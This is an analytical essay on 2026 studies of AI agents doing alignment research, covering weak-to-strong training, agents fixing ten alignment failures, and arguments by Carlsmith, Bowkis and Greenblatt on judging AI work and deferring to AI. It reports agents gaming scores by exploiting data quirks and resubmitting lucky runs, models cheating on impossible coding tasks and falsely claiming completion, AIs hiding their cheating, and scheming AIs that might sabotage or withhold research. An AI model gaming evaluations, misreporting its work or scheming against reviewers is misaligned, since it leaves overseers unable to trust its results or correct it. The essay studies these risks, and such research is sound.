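*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an early and fairly simple example of an AI agent doing alignment research. The agent starts from one case of a model misbehaving, writes many similar prompts, and retrains the model on better answers, adjusting the mix of training data as it goes. On an outside test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, the agent cut a small Qwen model's score from 68% to 42%. It did much less for a Llama model, which lost other abilities so easily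 that the agent used 85% of the training data to preserve them.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem more central to alignment. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. Researchers can't test this directly yet, so they use a weak model in place of the people and a stronger model in place of the smarter AI. They train the strong model on examples labelled by the weak model, which gets some of them wrong. If the strong model merely copies the weak one, it learns the mistakes too. Researchers hope it will instead draw on what it already knows and perform better than the weak model.

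The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered". Let *W* be the weak teacher's accuracy, *S* the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and *C* its accuracy after training on correct labels. The share of the gap recovered is

(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 64.6% recovers 4.6 of the 20 points, or 0.23 of the gap. One that gets it to 79.4% recovers 0.97.

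Wen and colleagues report those two scores, but the accuracies here are invented. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The humans tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues admit made the final test more like practice material.

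Results on other tasks and models are a better test of the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human result. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, and found an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the best, with an original score of 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on a large commercial model.

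The agents also tried to game the score by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, keeping the luckiest of many similar runs, and sometimes getting the right answers without solving the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified such entries.

People often doubt that AI systems have "research taste", a feel for which ideas will work. Anthropic suggests that trying a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of it. That seems right when attempts take little time and computing power and the score is reliable, because a computer can then find the best of a thousand mediocre ideas within days. But Anthropic also says that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the result doesn't mean its models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

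The problem was also chosen because solving it could help with research that is hard to score. If agents found a way for weak teachers to train strong students on any subject, developers could use it to train AI systems to make vaguer research judgments, such as whether a project is worth doing. The failure on Sonnet 4 suggests that this is still some way off.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach from one problem to ten. The study also appears under a bolder title that includes the word "reliably", but the narrower title fits the evidence better.

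For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to train a small model, and tried it for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could see each other's results. They weren't allowed to train on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

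Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The program measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these shares, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

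| Failure | What the small model did wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wanted | 96% |
| Deception | Stated something it knew to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in the material it was reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
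| Social bias | Let someone's demographic group shape what it wrote | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took harmful or secretive steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims that its source didn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it didn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

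For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one further benchmark from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases. The selected methods also did better in almost every setting of an audit in which another AI invents new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. These methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though even the largest was small, at about 14 billion parameters.

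This is much better evidence than a high score on a familiar test, but the result depended on how people designed the tests. When Chen and colleagues let one team practise on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other.

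Higher benchmark scores also brought little extra safety beyond the middle of the agents' rankings. On deception, the audit rated the untrained model 7.5 out of 10, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winning method lowered it to 2.1. The researchers checked four methods for each failure, so the pattern may not hold generally. If it does, a company could devote half its automated research to gains that appear only on the benchmark.

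All ten winning methods also made the small models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions. For five of the methods, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The methods still passed the study's test of general ability because the test could only detect larger drops with confidence.

In a separate week-long run, agents worked on all ten safety problems at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version reached 48, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 22. The researchers had expected this way of raising the score and prepared a test for it. Without that test, they would have accepted a much less useful model with more than twice the score.

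Cheating was less common than in April. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by luck, and none of the 39 became a reported result. But the monitor that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The low rate is therefore reassuring about careless cheating but is only weak evidence against scheming.

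### Comparing the agents with human researchers

On deception, the agents' best method did 20% better than the top human proposal. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%, but this comparison overstates the agents' lead. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all the proposals from six people.

Twenty-eight researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write down a training method, which the team then implemented. They had no chance to improve the method after seeing how it performed.

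That is a severe handicap, because machine-learning methods seldom work well the first time. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction, whereas the agents could correct theirs repeatedly. The agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but by then they had received many scores.

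The agents' figure is also too high because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each measured score by about three points (one standard deviation), the top score would be about eight points above the true value. The hidden benchmarks show that the agents' improvements were real, but the comparison with people is still unfair.

Chen and colleagues see the results as support for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find. They don't claim to have compared people and agents directly. A fair comparison would give both access to the same chips and scores for the same 48 hours, then judge their final methods on a new hidden test.

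The difference in cost may matter more than whether agents or human researchers do better work. The study paid its researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Even if a good researcher who could revise an idea would do better than the agents, a company could afford to run agents on far more problems.

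### Whether human ideas helped the agents

The researchers also used the 30 human ideas to start 30 new runs, one idea per run. The agents had to try the idea faithfully first, but could abandon it later. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Of the results, this one is the most relevant to extra human effort.

Chen and colleagues then gave five agents on the same team a different human idea each, using jailbreaks as the test. This didn't help either. The agents started with a wider range of methods, but after about 20 attempts they had converged on much the same ones as the other teams.

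Every team, with or without a human idea, had read a survey of published research, and humans had produced most of the ideas in it. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. The experiment therefore measured how much agents who already had the literature gained from one more idea, supplied by a person who had eight hours to think. Chen and colleagues say it doesn't test whether human ideas help in general.

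Human direction did make a difference in the April study. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans had. Specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance worked much worse than vague directions. Telling agents where to look may therefore be more useful than telling them what to do, or the literature survey in the August study may already have supplied enough variety. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

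People also chose the failures, assembled the benchmarks and thought of the side effects to check for. The agents' success owed much to those decisions, as the team that practised on one benchmark shows. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which tested how much people matter when agents create benchmarks, also found that people "still play a pivotal role", especially in coming up with ideas.

On scored problems, an extra researcher should probably design better tests, because the agents can find solutions on their own. The August result doesn't show how well agents would do on work that is hard to check, where they have no reliable score for recognizing that an idea has failed.

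### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

Most of these experiments used a strong AI to train a much weaker one. The companies' plan requires the reverse. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable (158 against 156 on a general index).

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples, and training on it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%.

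Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the companies' plan, and its result is impressive for so little data. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the agent was working directly to raise the audit score. The audit covered only ten known failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others. A successor with a hidden goal outside those ten categories could get the same 65%. No one checked whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

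Chen and colleagues also expect this kind of research to slow down as models improve. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each needed only half an hour of training. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each test of a remedy would also take days. Even excellent automated researchers might then fall behind those working on capabilities.

### Open research questions

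In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research where there is no score to improve. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't have found the answers online or learned them in training. An agent tried to answer each question and write a paper, which the original authors graded as conference reviewers.

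Only one of the two questions was closely related to alignment. It came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, and was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model was trained on.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had done so well on the ten failures. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, a separate budget for chips, and web access. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. They did all the engineering without human help, except for help with one fault in the software around them. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed co-workers beforehand, and nearly all of them expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

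Both papers were still clear rejections. The authors gave the paper on personas a score of 2 out of 6 and the other paper a 1. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and moved on to something less interesting. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.

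The agents failed even though other AI systems reviewed their drafts on request and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. On a scored problem, an agent that gives up on a good idea too early can still do well with one of the next hundred, but these agents had no score and had to recognise for themselves which idea deserved another three days.

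The personas team did find one of the agent's results interesting. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave more widely, but training it to imitate only the style of misaligned answers did not. The agents also reported their negative results honestly, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to cheat. AI engineers that work tirelessly and report honestly could still be very valuable to a company, even if someone else has to choose the experiments.

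Two papers are a small sample. The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the work and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Six days is also much less than the months the graders had spent on those questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have affected how they designed the study. They repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same problems, which makes it less likely that a fault in the original set-up caused them.

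They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so the result could soon be out of date, but for now it is hard to dismiss. The same model outdid one-off proposals from experienced researchers when it had a score to improve, but couldn't produce a publishable paper without one. The August study alone would make automated alignment research seem much further along than it is.

### What to test next

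This evidence mainly helps developers decide which problems to give to AI, one of the five choices they have to make in crunch time. They can already hand over the search for fixes to well-understood failures, provided that people supply several different tests and keep some of them hidden from the AI. They would be unwise to leave agents alone with an open question about alignment and rely on the answer. The experiments are also useful for planning how to check the AI's work, since in both Anthropic studies people had to look for tricks that raised the score without solving the problem.

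Nobody yet knows whether extra human effort improves open-ended research, but an experiment could test this. Researchers could take 30 unpublished alignment questions and give each to three teams of agents. One team would work alone, one would get 20 hours of an experienced researcher's time, and one would get extra computing worth the same amount. At $150 an hour, the human help would cost $3,000, the same as each agent's budget for running its model in the Kirgis study. Experts would then grade the teams' papers, mixed with some written by humans, without knowing who had produced each one.

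There would be a good case for bringing more people into alignment research during crunch time if the teams with human help did clearly better than those with extra computing, and a much weaker one if extra computing worked just as well. The graders could misjudge some of the papers, so it would help to include questions that later experiments can settle.

Developers need a different test to decide when to defer to AI. One group could secretly train a hidden goal into an early version of a new model, choosing one that no existing benchmark measures. A second group would then ask a slightly weaker model to align it, as Chen and colleagues did with Sonnet 5. If the weaker model found and removed the goal in repeated trials, developers would have some reason to trust it with its successor. If it raised the audit score but left the goal in place, they would know that a good score was not enough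 to justify that trust.

Experiments on agents can't show what share of its AI labour a company will give to safety, or whether its leaders will stop when the evidence is bad. To judge that, outsiders have to look at whether companies give safety agents more computing power now that the agents have proved cheap, and whether they ever delay a model because of what the agents find.

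## Whether people can judge the AIs' work and when to stop checking it

A company deciding whether to trust its next model has to weigh experiments, arguments and expert opinions, many of them produced by AI, because there is no single score it can use. It may not discover a mistake until the model is in use. The agents that did so well on scored problems in 2026 learned from a program which ideas had failed. In much of alignment research, people have to make that judgment themselves, or else stop checking and defer to the AIs.

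### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest case is a scored problem, where people only have to check whether a number has improved. For instance, if researchers train a model to flatter its users less, they can count its flattering answers before and after the training.

In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits the other data, and what it predicts. He gives the example of an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained language models on insecure computer code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Other researchers can't use a score to settle what that result means, but they can repeat the experiment and test rival explanations. Carlsmith also counts mathematics as normal science, because people are fairly good at checking proofs.

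Carlsmith calls work that is hard to check "conceptual research". Examples in alignment include attempts to define agency precisely, overall strategies for making AI safe, and safety cases. The category depends on how people can check the work, not how much deep thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

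Work can move from one group to another. Ideas about deceptive AI were purely conceptual until models became capable enough for researchers to test those ideas. But this change doesn't help a company that has to decide before the test is possible.

Carlsmith worries that people won't be able to tell when AI has done conceptual research well, because they have a poor record of judging such work. Physicists and biologists have made a lot of progress that nearly all experts accept, while philosophers and political thinkers still disagree. He doesn't assume that AI will be bad at conceptual work. In 2025 he already found the best models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and this work can proceed without waiting for experiments to finish.

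### Judging the work and judging where it came from

Someone can check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by working through its claims or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. Carlsmith calls the first output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation. The two are hard to separate in practice. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but those qualities are evidence only because people like Bob find it hard to invent such a story. The same alibi would be very weak evidence if Bob were a superintelligence.

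Suppose an AI doing alignment research claims to have found the part of a model that causes the model to give a certain false answer. Reviewers can judge this output by altering that part and seeing whether the answer changes, without knowing anything about the AI that made the claim.

To judge the process, researchers can study how an AI's behaviour carries over from tasks people can grade to tasks they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two, but not three. Researchers could train an AI on problems of difficulty one, test it on difficulty two, and use the result as evidence of how well it would do at difficulty three. They could do the same with alignment questions, starting with ones that experts have already settled.

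Researchers judge each other's work partly by who produced it, without noticing that they do. They usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to find the truth. An AI may instead have learned to appeal to its reviewers' biases or to cheat on whatever check they use. Sometimes reviewers will have no idea what to think of its work. Alignment experts also disagree about which existing research is good, so they may disagree about whether an AI is as good as a top expert.

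Opinions differ on how hard it already is to judge AIs' work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger writes that people can still understand what models do by reading through it. They sometimes want an AI's help with a transcript, but only because it is so long. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), however, Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially when the work is hard to check. He often feels that he is making great progress with an AI and later finds that things were going much less well. The systems often don't mention their own cheating, and another AI that takes over the project may be misled by the first one's write-up.

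Greenblatt is drawing on his own experience, not on measurements. His account is also compatible with Hubinger's view, because people may be able to understand every step of an AI's work but not have time to read it all.

### Testable research first

Carlsmith wants companies to first automate experimental alignment research, which people can check. Much of this research would go towards finding better ways of judging conceptual research. The experiments would show which methods help people recognise good work and how far an AI's good behaviour on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. Companies could then use the best methods on questions that no experiment can answer.

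He suggests, for example, keeping recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. Physicists who know little about string theory would then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help. If they regularly succeeded, researchers would have a method that lets people get good work out of an AI in a subject they can't judge. In philosophy, researchers could put subtle mistakes into arguments, find people who miss them, and see what sort of AI help lets those people spot the mistakes. Researchers can also use forecasting as a test, by training an AI only on data up to a certain date and then asking it about later events.

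Researchers can only run these tests on questions with known answers, or at least ones where experts mostly agree, so the plan could fail if the results don't carry over to other questions. A method that works for string theory may not work for a safety case, where experts don't agree on what a good answer looks like.

Perhaps no method will help much. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new string theory, however cleverly someone divided the task. Experts may be in the same position once AI systems do better research than they can. He thinks the problem is much easier when the AIs' work is at the level of top human experts, which is all an alignment MVP requires.

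A company with six months may also have to make its decision before the experiments have produced useful methods that people can apply to conceptual questions. Some conceptual work may have to come before the experiments, because people need a theory of what could go wrong to know which experiments to run.

Carlsmith's order still seems right, since a company that began with the conceptual work would have even less idea whether to believe the results. But the company would have to accept that the experiments might show it can't judge the AI's conceptual work, and then it would have no good reason to rely on that work.

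### Errors that nobody is hiding

Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute think this kind of programme could go badly wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they consider a company whose research looks convincing, passes extensive human checks, and strongly indicates that a dangerous model is safe. That company would be worse off than one that knew it had failed to find a solution.

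Chen and colleagues cite this argument in their August 2026 study of ten alignment failures. They consider work on these failures comparatively safe to automate because they can test fixes with a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. They warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Bowkis and his co-authors point out that alignment is harder to measure than capability. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful system would do serious harm, so researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker systems. People then have to judge how much this evidence reveals about the real danger, and they may make systematic errors.

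Scientists have often shared mistaken judgements. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley tested it in 1887 and Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct themselves because experiments kept exposing their errors. In alignment, people might discover such an error only by deploying a misaligned system.

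Human alignment researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that reviewers will find an AI's errors harder to spot. One is that developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, which removes most of the errors people notice and leaves most of the others. Suppose a system makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones before training, and three obvious errors and nine subtle ones afterward. Its work is much better, but three-quarters of the remaining errors are the kind reviewers miss.

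AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. They can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and their arguments may eventually become too strange for people to follow. Once they invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that tries to improve results on it.

Today's systems make errors. Bowkis and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. But people caught these errors, so they aren't examples of undetected ones. This argument depends most on how many serious errors get through a careful review of AI-written alignment research, and nobody has measured that.

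### How ten good papers can mislead

A safety assessment can be wrong even if no single paper in it contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together they look very reassuring, but perhaps all ten assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do, and nobody has noticed how much the assessment depends on it.

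Some made-up numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose the company begins by thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper reports a result that is half as likely if the model is scheming as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten results would be just as likely from a scheming model as from an honest one. The odds of scheming are then

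0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.2,

or a probability of about 17%. A company that overlooked the shared theory would think the danger was less than a hundredth of its true size.

After a hundred more papers of the same kind, the probability of scheming would still be about 17%. But if one good experiment reduced the doubt about the theory from 20% to 5%, that probability would fall to about 5%. Someone looking for useful work in crunch time should therefore try to find out what the existing evidence has in common and test that.

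Mistakes in the AIs' work may be hard to find. The AI systems that wrote the papers are copies of one model, so they may share biases, and human reviewers share biases too. Three papers can depend on one another in a way that people miss when they compare them in pairs. A company could ask an AI to pick out the few papers that matter most, but it would then be relying on the AI's judgment.

People could also divide the assessment into smaller questions. Bowkis and colleagues think this is useful if people can judge the smaller questions better. But some of those questions will still be difficult, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. Somebody also has to combine the answers, and existing methods don't cover answers that depend on each other.

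Another suggestion is to have an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second AI would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The new studies would be judged by how accurate its predictions were. This would give people much less to read, but if all the original papers were wrong in the same way, even the best-scoring studies would repeat the error.

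### What scheming changes

If an AI is scheming, people have to look for deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's work. A manager who expects ordinary mistakes can use much lower standards than one who suspects the employee wants the company to fail. Human science has a good record of correcting errors, but it has rarely faced large numbers of researchers trying to sabotage it.

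Scheming also makes it harder to judge an AI by its record. If an honest AI does well on problems of difficulty one and two, it will probably do fairly well at difficulty three. A schemer might do well on the first two only because people can grade them. It could do excellent work in biology and poor work in alignment, so success in other sciences would be much weaker evidence that its alignment research is good. It could also withhold its best ideas, which reviewers couldn't easily detect even if they can reject bad research. Besides checking the research, people have to stop the AI from doing harm in other ways.

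People would then have to rely mainly on checking the work itself, which they do best when experiments can test it. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about getting useful experimental research from a scheming AI than useful conceptual research, though he still finds the idea frightening. He thinks a company that seems to be heading toward relying on such an AI should first look for another plan, such as capability restraint. If it goes ahead anyway, he thinks it should continue only until it has learned how to rule out scheming.

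He thinks the problem might be avoided altogether, because the first systems able to do top-level alignment research may not be schemers. A system can work on limited, short-term tasks without having long-term goals of its own. In April 2025 he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. Companies have since built much more capable models, so his judgement needs fresh evidence.

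Clymer is also fairly hopeful. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), he imagines handing the work to simulated copies of Eliezer Yudkowsky, varied slightly so that they go wrong in different ways and can notice and repair one another's faults. He doesn't know whether this would work, but he thinks people have a better chance of detecting an AI that only pretends to be aligned than of predicting how it will behave in a new situation. His idea depends on the copies being different enough. Bowkis and colleagues expect copies of one model to share many of their errors, and none of the copies would notice a flaw they all share.

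### Deferring to the least capable AI that suffices

At some point a company may find that people can't check the AIs' work well enough or fast enough to be of much use. It then has to decide whether to defer to the AIs. Greenblatt's February 2026 essay for Redwood Research is about how to defer as safely as possible in a hurry, though he would much prefer to have more time.

He makes some large assumptions, the most important being that someone has dealt with scheming separately, so the systems that take over the work aren't schemers. He also assumes that nobody has tampered with the systems' training or can hijack them later, and that they don't act differently just because they are obviously being tested. Under these assumptions, a company can learn a lot about a system by watching what it does.

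Greenblatt would choose a system only slightly more capable than the job requires, because stronger systems are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. He argues that such a system would still be fast enough. People would need at least a few months to work out how to defer safely, and compared with that delay, it matters little whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times faster than a person. If the AI needs a more capable successor, it can decide whether to build one after much more thought than people would have had time for.

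The system still needs judgement about as good as that of top human experts, including on strategy and philosophy, where it will get almost no feedback. It also has to stay aligned while doing the equivalent of decades of work. Greenblatt guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting a system to do this reliably for about a month, and that extending that from a month to a decade is easier.

One objection is that top experts disagree enormously about AI risk, so matching them may not be enough. Greenblatt thinks a system with the judgement of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares would probably be good enough, despite their disagreements. Its mistakes might make the work five times slower, but he doesn't think they would greatly increase the risk if the system had a moderate amount of time. This seems too relaxed, because Soares believes that a human-level AI couldn't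 solve alignment. If he is right, a system that disagreed with him might continue when it ought to stop.

There may also be no weak AI that is good enough to defer to. Top experts can learn a new subject from very little information, and deference may require an AI that can do the same. But an AI that learned so efficiently could study far more material than a person can in a lifetime, and might soon be vastly superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that deference doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident. If it does, even the least capable AI that people could defer to would be extremely dangerous.

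A company can also defer to AIs on some tasks and not others. If a system does good technical research but makes poor strategic decisions, people can keep making those decisions until a later system is better at them.

### The basin of good deference

The first system doesn't have to be perfect if it can improve its successors. Greenblatt hopes that a good enough system would work on making the next one more aligned, wiser and more competent, and that the next one would do the same. He calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". The image is of a ball that rolls towards the bottom of a bowl if it lands inside the rim and rolls away if it lands outside.

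The idea extends an older one about AI systems that accept correction. Such a system would help people fix whatever made it resist correction, so it would become easier to correct over time. Greenblatt's idea also requires each generation of AI to have better judgement than the last, because a system could willingly accept correction and still make a disastrous decision.

Suppose the first system has ten serious flaws in its judgement. If each generation has 80% as many flaws as the one before, there will be about three after five generations. If each has 120% as many, there will be about 25. Whether the number falls or grows might depend on how many flaws the first system has. A system with few flaws could find and repair most of them, while one with many might not recognise them as flaws.

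Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how easy it is to enter. He thinks the more likely problem is that it is very hard to enter. If there is no basin, people could still defer to AI on other tasks, but they couldn't rely on it to keep making its successors trustworthy. They would need some other way for the process to end safely.

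The argument of Bowkis and colleagues also applies here, because making the next system wiser is about as hard to check as any work can be. A group of AI systems with the same mistaken idea could pass it on to every successor and honestly believe that each generation was better than the last. Greenblatt's assumption about scheming doesn't exclude this, but he says the systems would have to avoid deluding themselves and becoming an echo chamber, and he suggests combining several different ways of reasoning. How well that works would depend on how different those ways of reasoning really were.

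### The tax

Staying in the basin takes effort in addition to the work of making each generation more capable. Greenblatt calls this extra effort a tax and expresses it as a percentage of the effort that goes into capabilities. At 50%, a company that puts two units of effort into capabilities has to put one more into keeping its systems trustworthy. The tax could be almost nothing if researchers have already found methods that keep working on more capable systems. It could also be 1,000%, or ten times the effort that goes into capabilities.

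The tax matters because other dangers won't wait. Suppose, as an example, that the systems in charge need two months of capabilities work to reach a level at which they can handle any outside danger. A careless rival will reach that level in three months, so the company has a lead of one month. It has a fixed amount of computing power, and any work on trustworthiness delays the work on capabilities. If the tax is *t*, the systems need

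2 × (1 + *t*) months.

With a tax of 50%, they need exactly three months, which is their whole lead, and with a tax of 100% they need four months and finish a month too late. Taking less care would let them finish sooner but make them more likely to leave the basin.

Greenblatt suggests that the systems could also gain time by helping to arrange an agreement with other countries, arguing for new policies, or sharing their safety methods with rivals to make the rivals less dangerous. In the example with a 100% tax, an agreement that delayed the rival by five weeks would be enough. The systems don't need all the time at the start, as long as they keep gaining more before they run out.

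Greenblatt expects the tax to fall eventually. He thinks work on trustworthiness benefits more from extra thinking, and less from extra chips, than capabilities work does, and AI would make much more thinking available. Suppose the tax is 100% on the first month of capabilities work and 20% on the second. The systems then need 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 months, so they are about six days late. A company that planned for the average tax might underestimate how much of its lead it would need at the beginning.

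### A guess of over 90%

Greenblatt guesses that if deference starts well, the AI systems have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. He puts a question mark after the figure and doesn't calculate it. If the systems work 50 times faster than people, each copy could do about four years of work in that month, and there might be many thousands of copies.

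The figure isn't the chance that the companies' plan will succeed. As an illustration, suppose there is an 80% chance that the first systems to take over aren't schemers, and a 70% chance that they are otherwise good enough. With a 90% chance of success after that, the chance of everything going well is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504,

or about 50%. The other half wouldn't all be disasters, because a company might notice the problem in time and decide not to defer.

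Greenblatt's estimate assumes the AIs aren't scheming, and how much of the risk this leaves out depends on the company. On the path he expects by default, he thinks somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from schemers. But for a company that tries hard, acts sensibly and has months to spare, he thinks most of the remaining risk comes from scheming, so his estimate leaves out most of the danger in that case.

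### Research that would help a company decide

Greenblatt treats the choice of when to defer to AI systems as a trade-off. Each extra month people spend preparing can improve the start but leaves the AI systems less time afterwards. Suppose a company that defers now has a 60% chance of a good start and, given a good start, a 95% chance of success. If it waits a month, those chances are 70% and 85%. Its overall chance of success is 57% if it defers now and 59.5% if it waits. Nobody could estimate such numbers precisely enough to rely on that difference, but researchers could find out whether the extra month would help a lot or hardly at all.

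The most useful research would show how AI systems behave on work that people can't check. Greenblatt suggests training systems with deliberately worse supervision, then testing them on tasks that experts can still grade. If their work gets much worse as the supervision weakens, they will probably do badly on tasks that nobody can supervise well. If it hardly changes, the company has some reason to trust them further. He would like to graph performance on longer and harder tasks against the quality of supervision, though he doubts the results will be that neat.

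Unpublished research could provide another test. According to Greenblatt, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk have unreleased conceptual work, some of which may resemble the hardest work a company would hand over to AI systems. If the work has stayed private, the systems can't have learned the answers in training, so researchers could see whether the systems reach the same ideas or better ones.

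A company could also hold a long trial before it defers to the systems. If it plans to let them work for five months after that, it could first have them spend one month on a less dangerous project. At 50 times human speed, each copy would do about four years of work in that month, but people might then need years to check it. Greenblatt considers this a bigger difficulty than the cost of the trial or extrapolating from one month to five.

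Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test that is easier to grade. Teams of non-experts would use AI to tackle research problems that others solved after the AI's training data ended. Researchers could try different ways of organising the teams and reviewing their work, and see which most often lead to the right answer. This could also show whether several reviewers catch more errors than one or miss the same ones.

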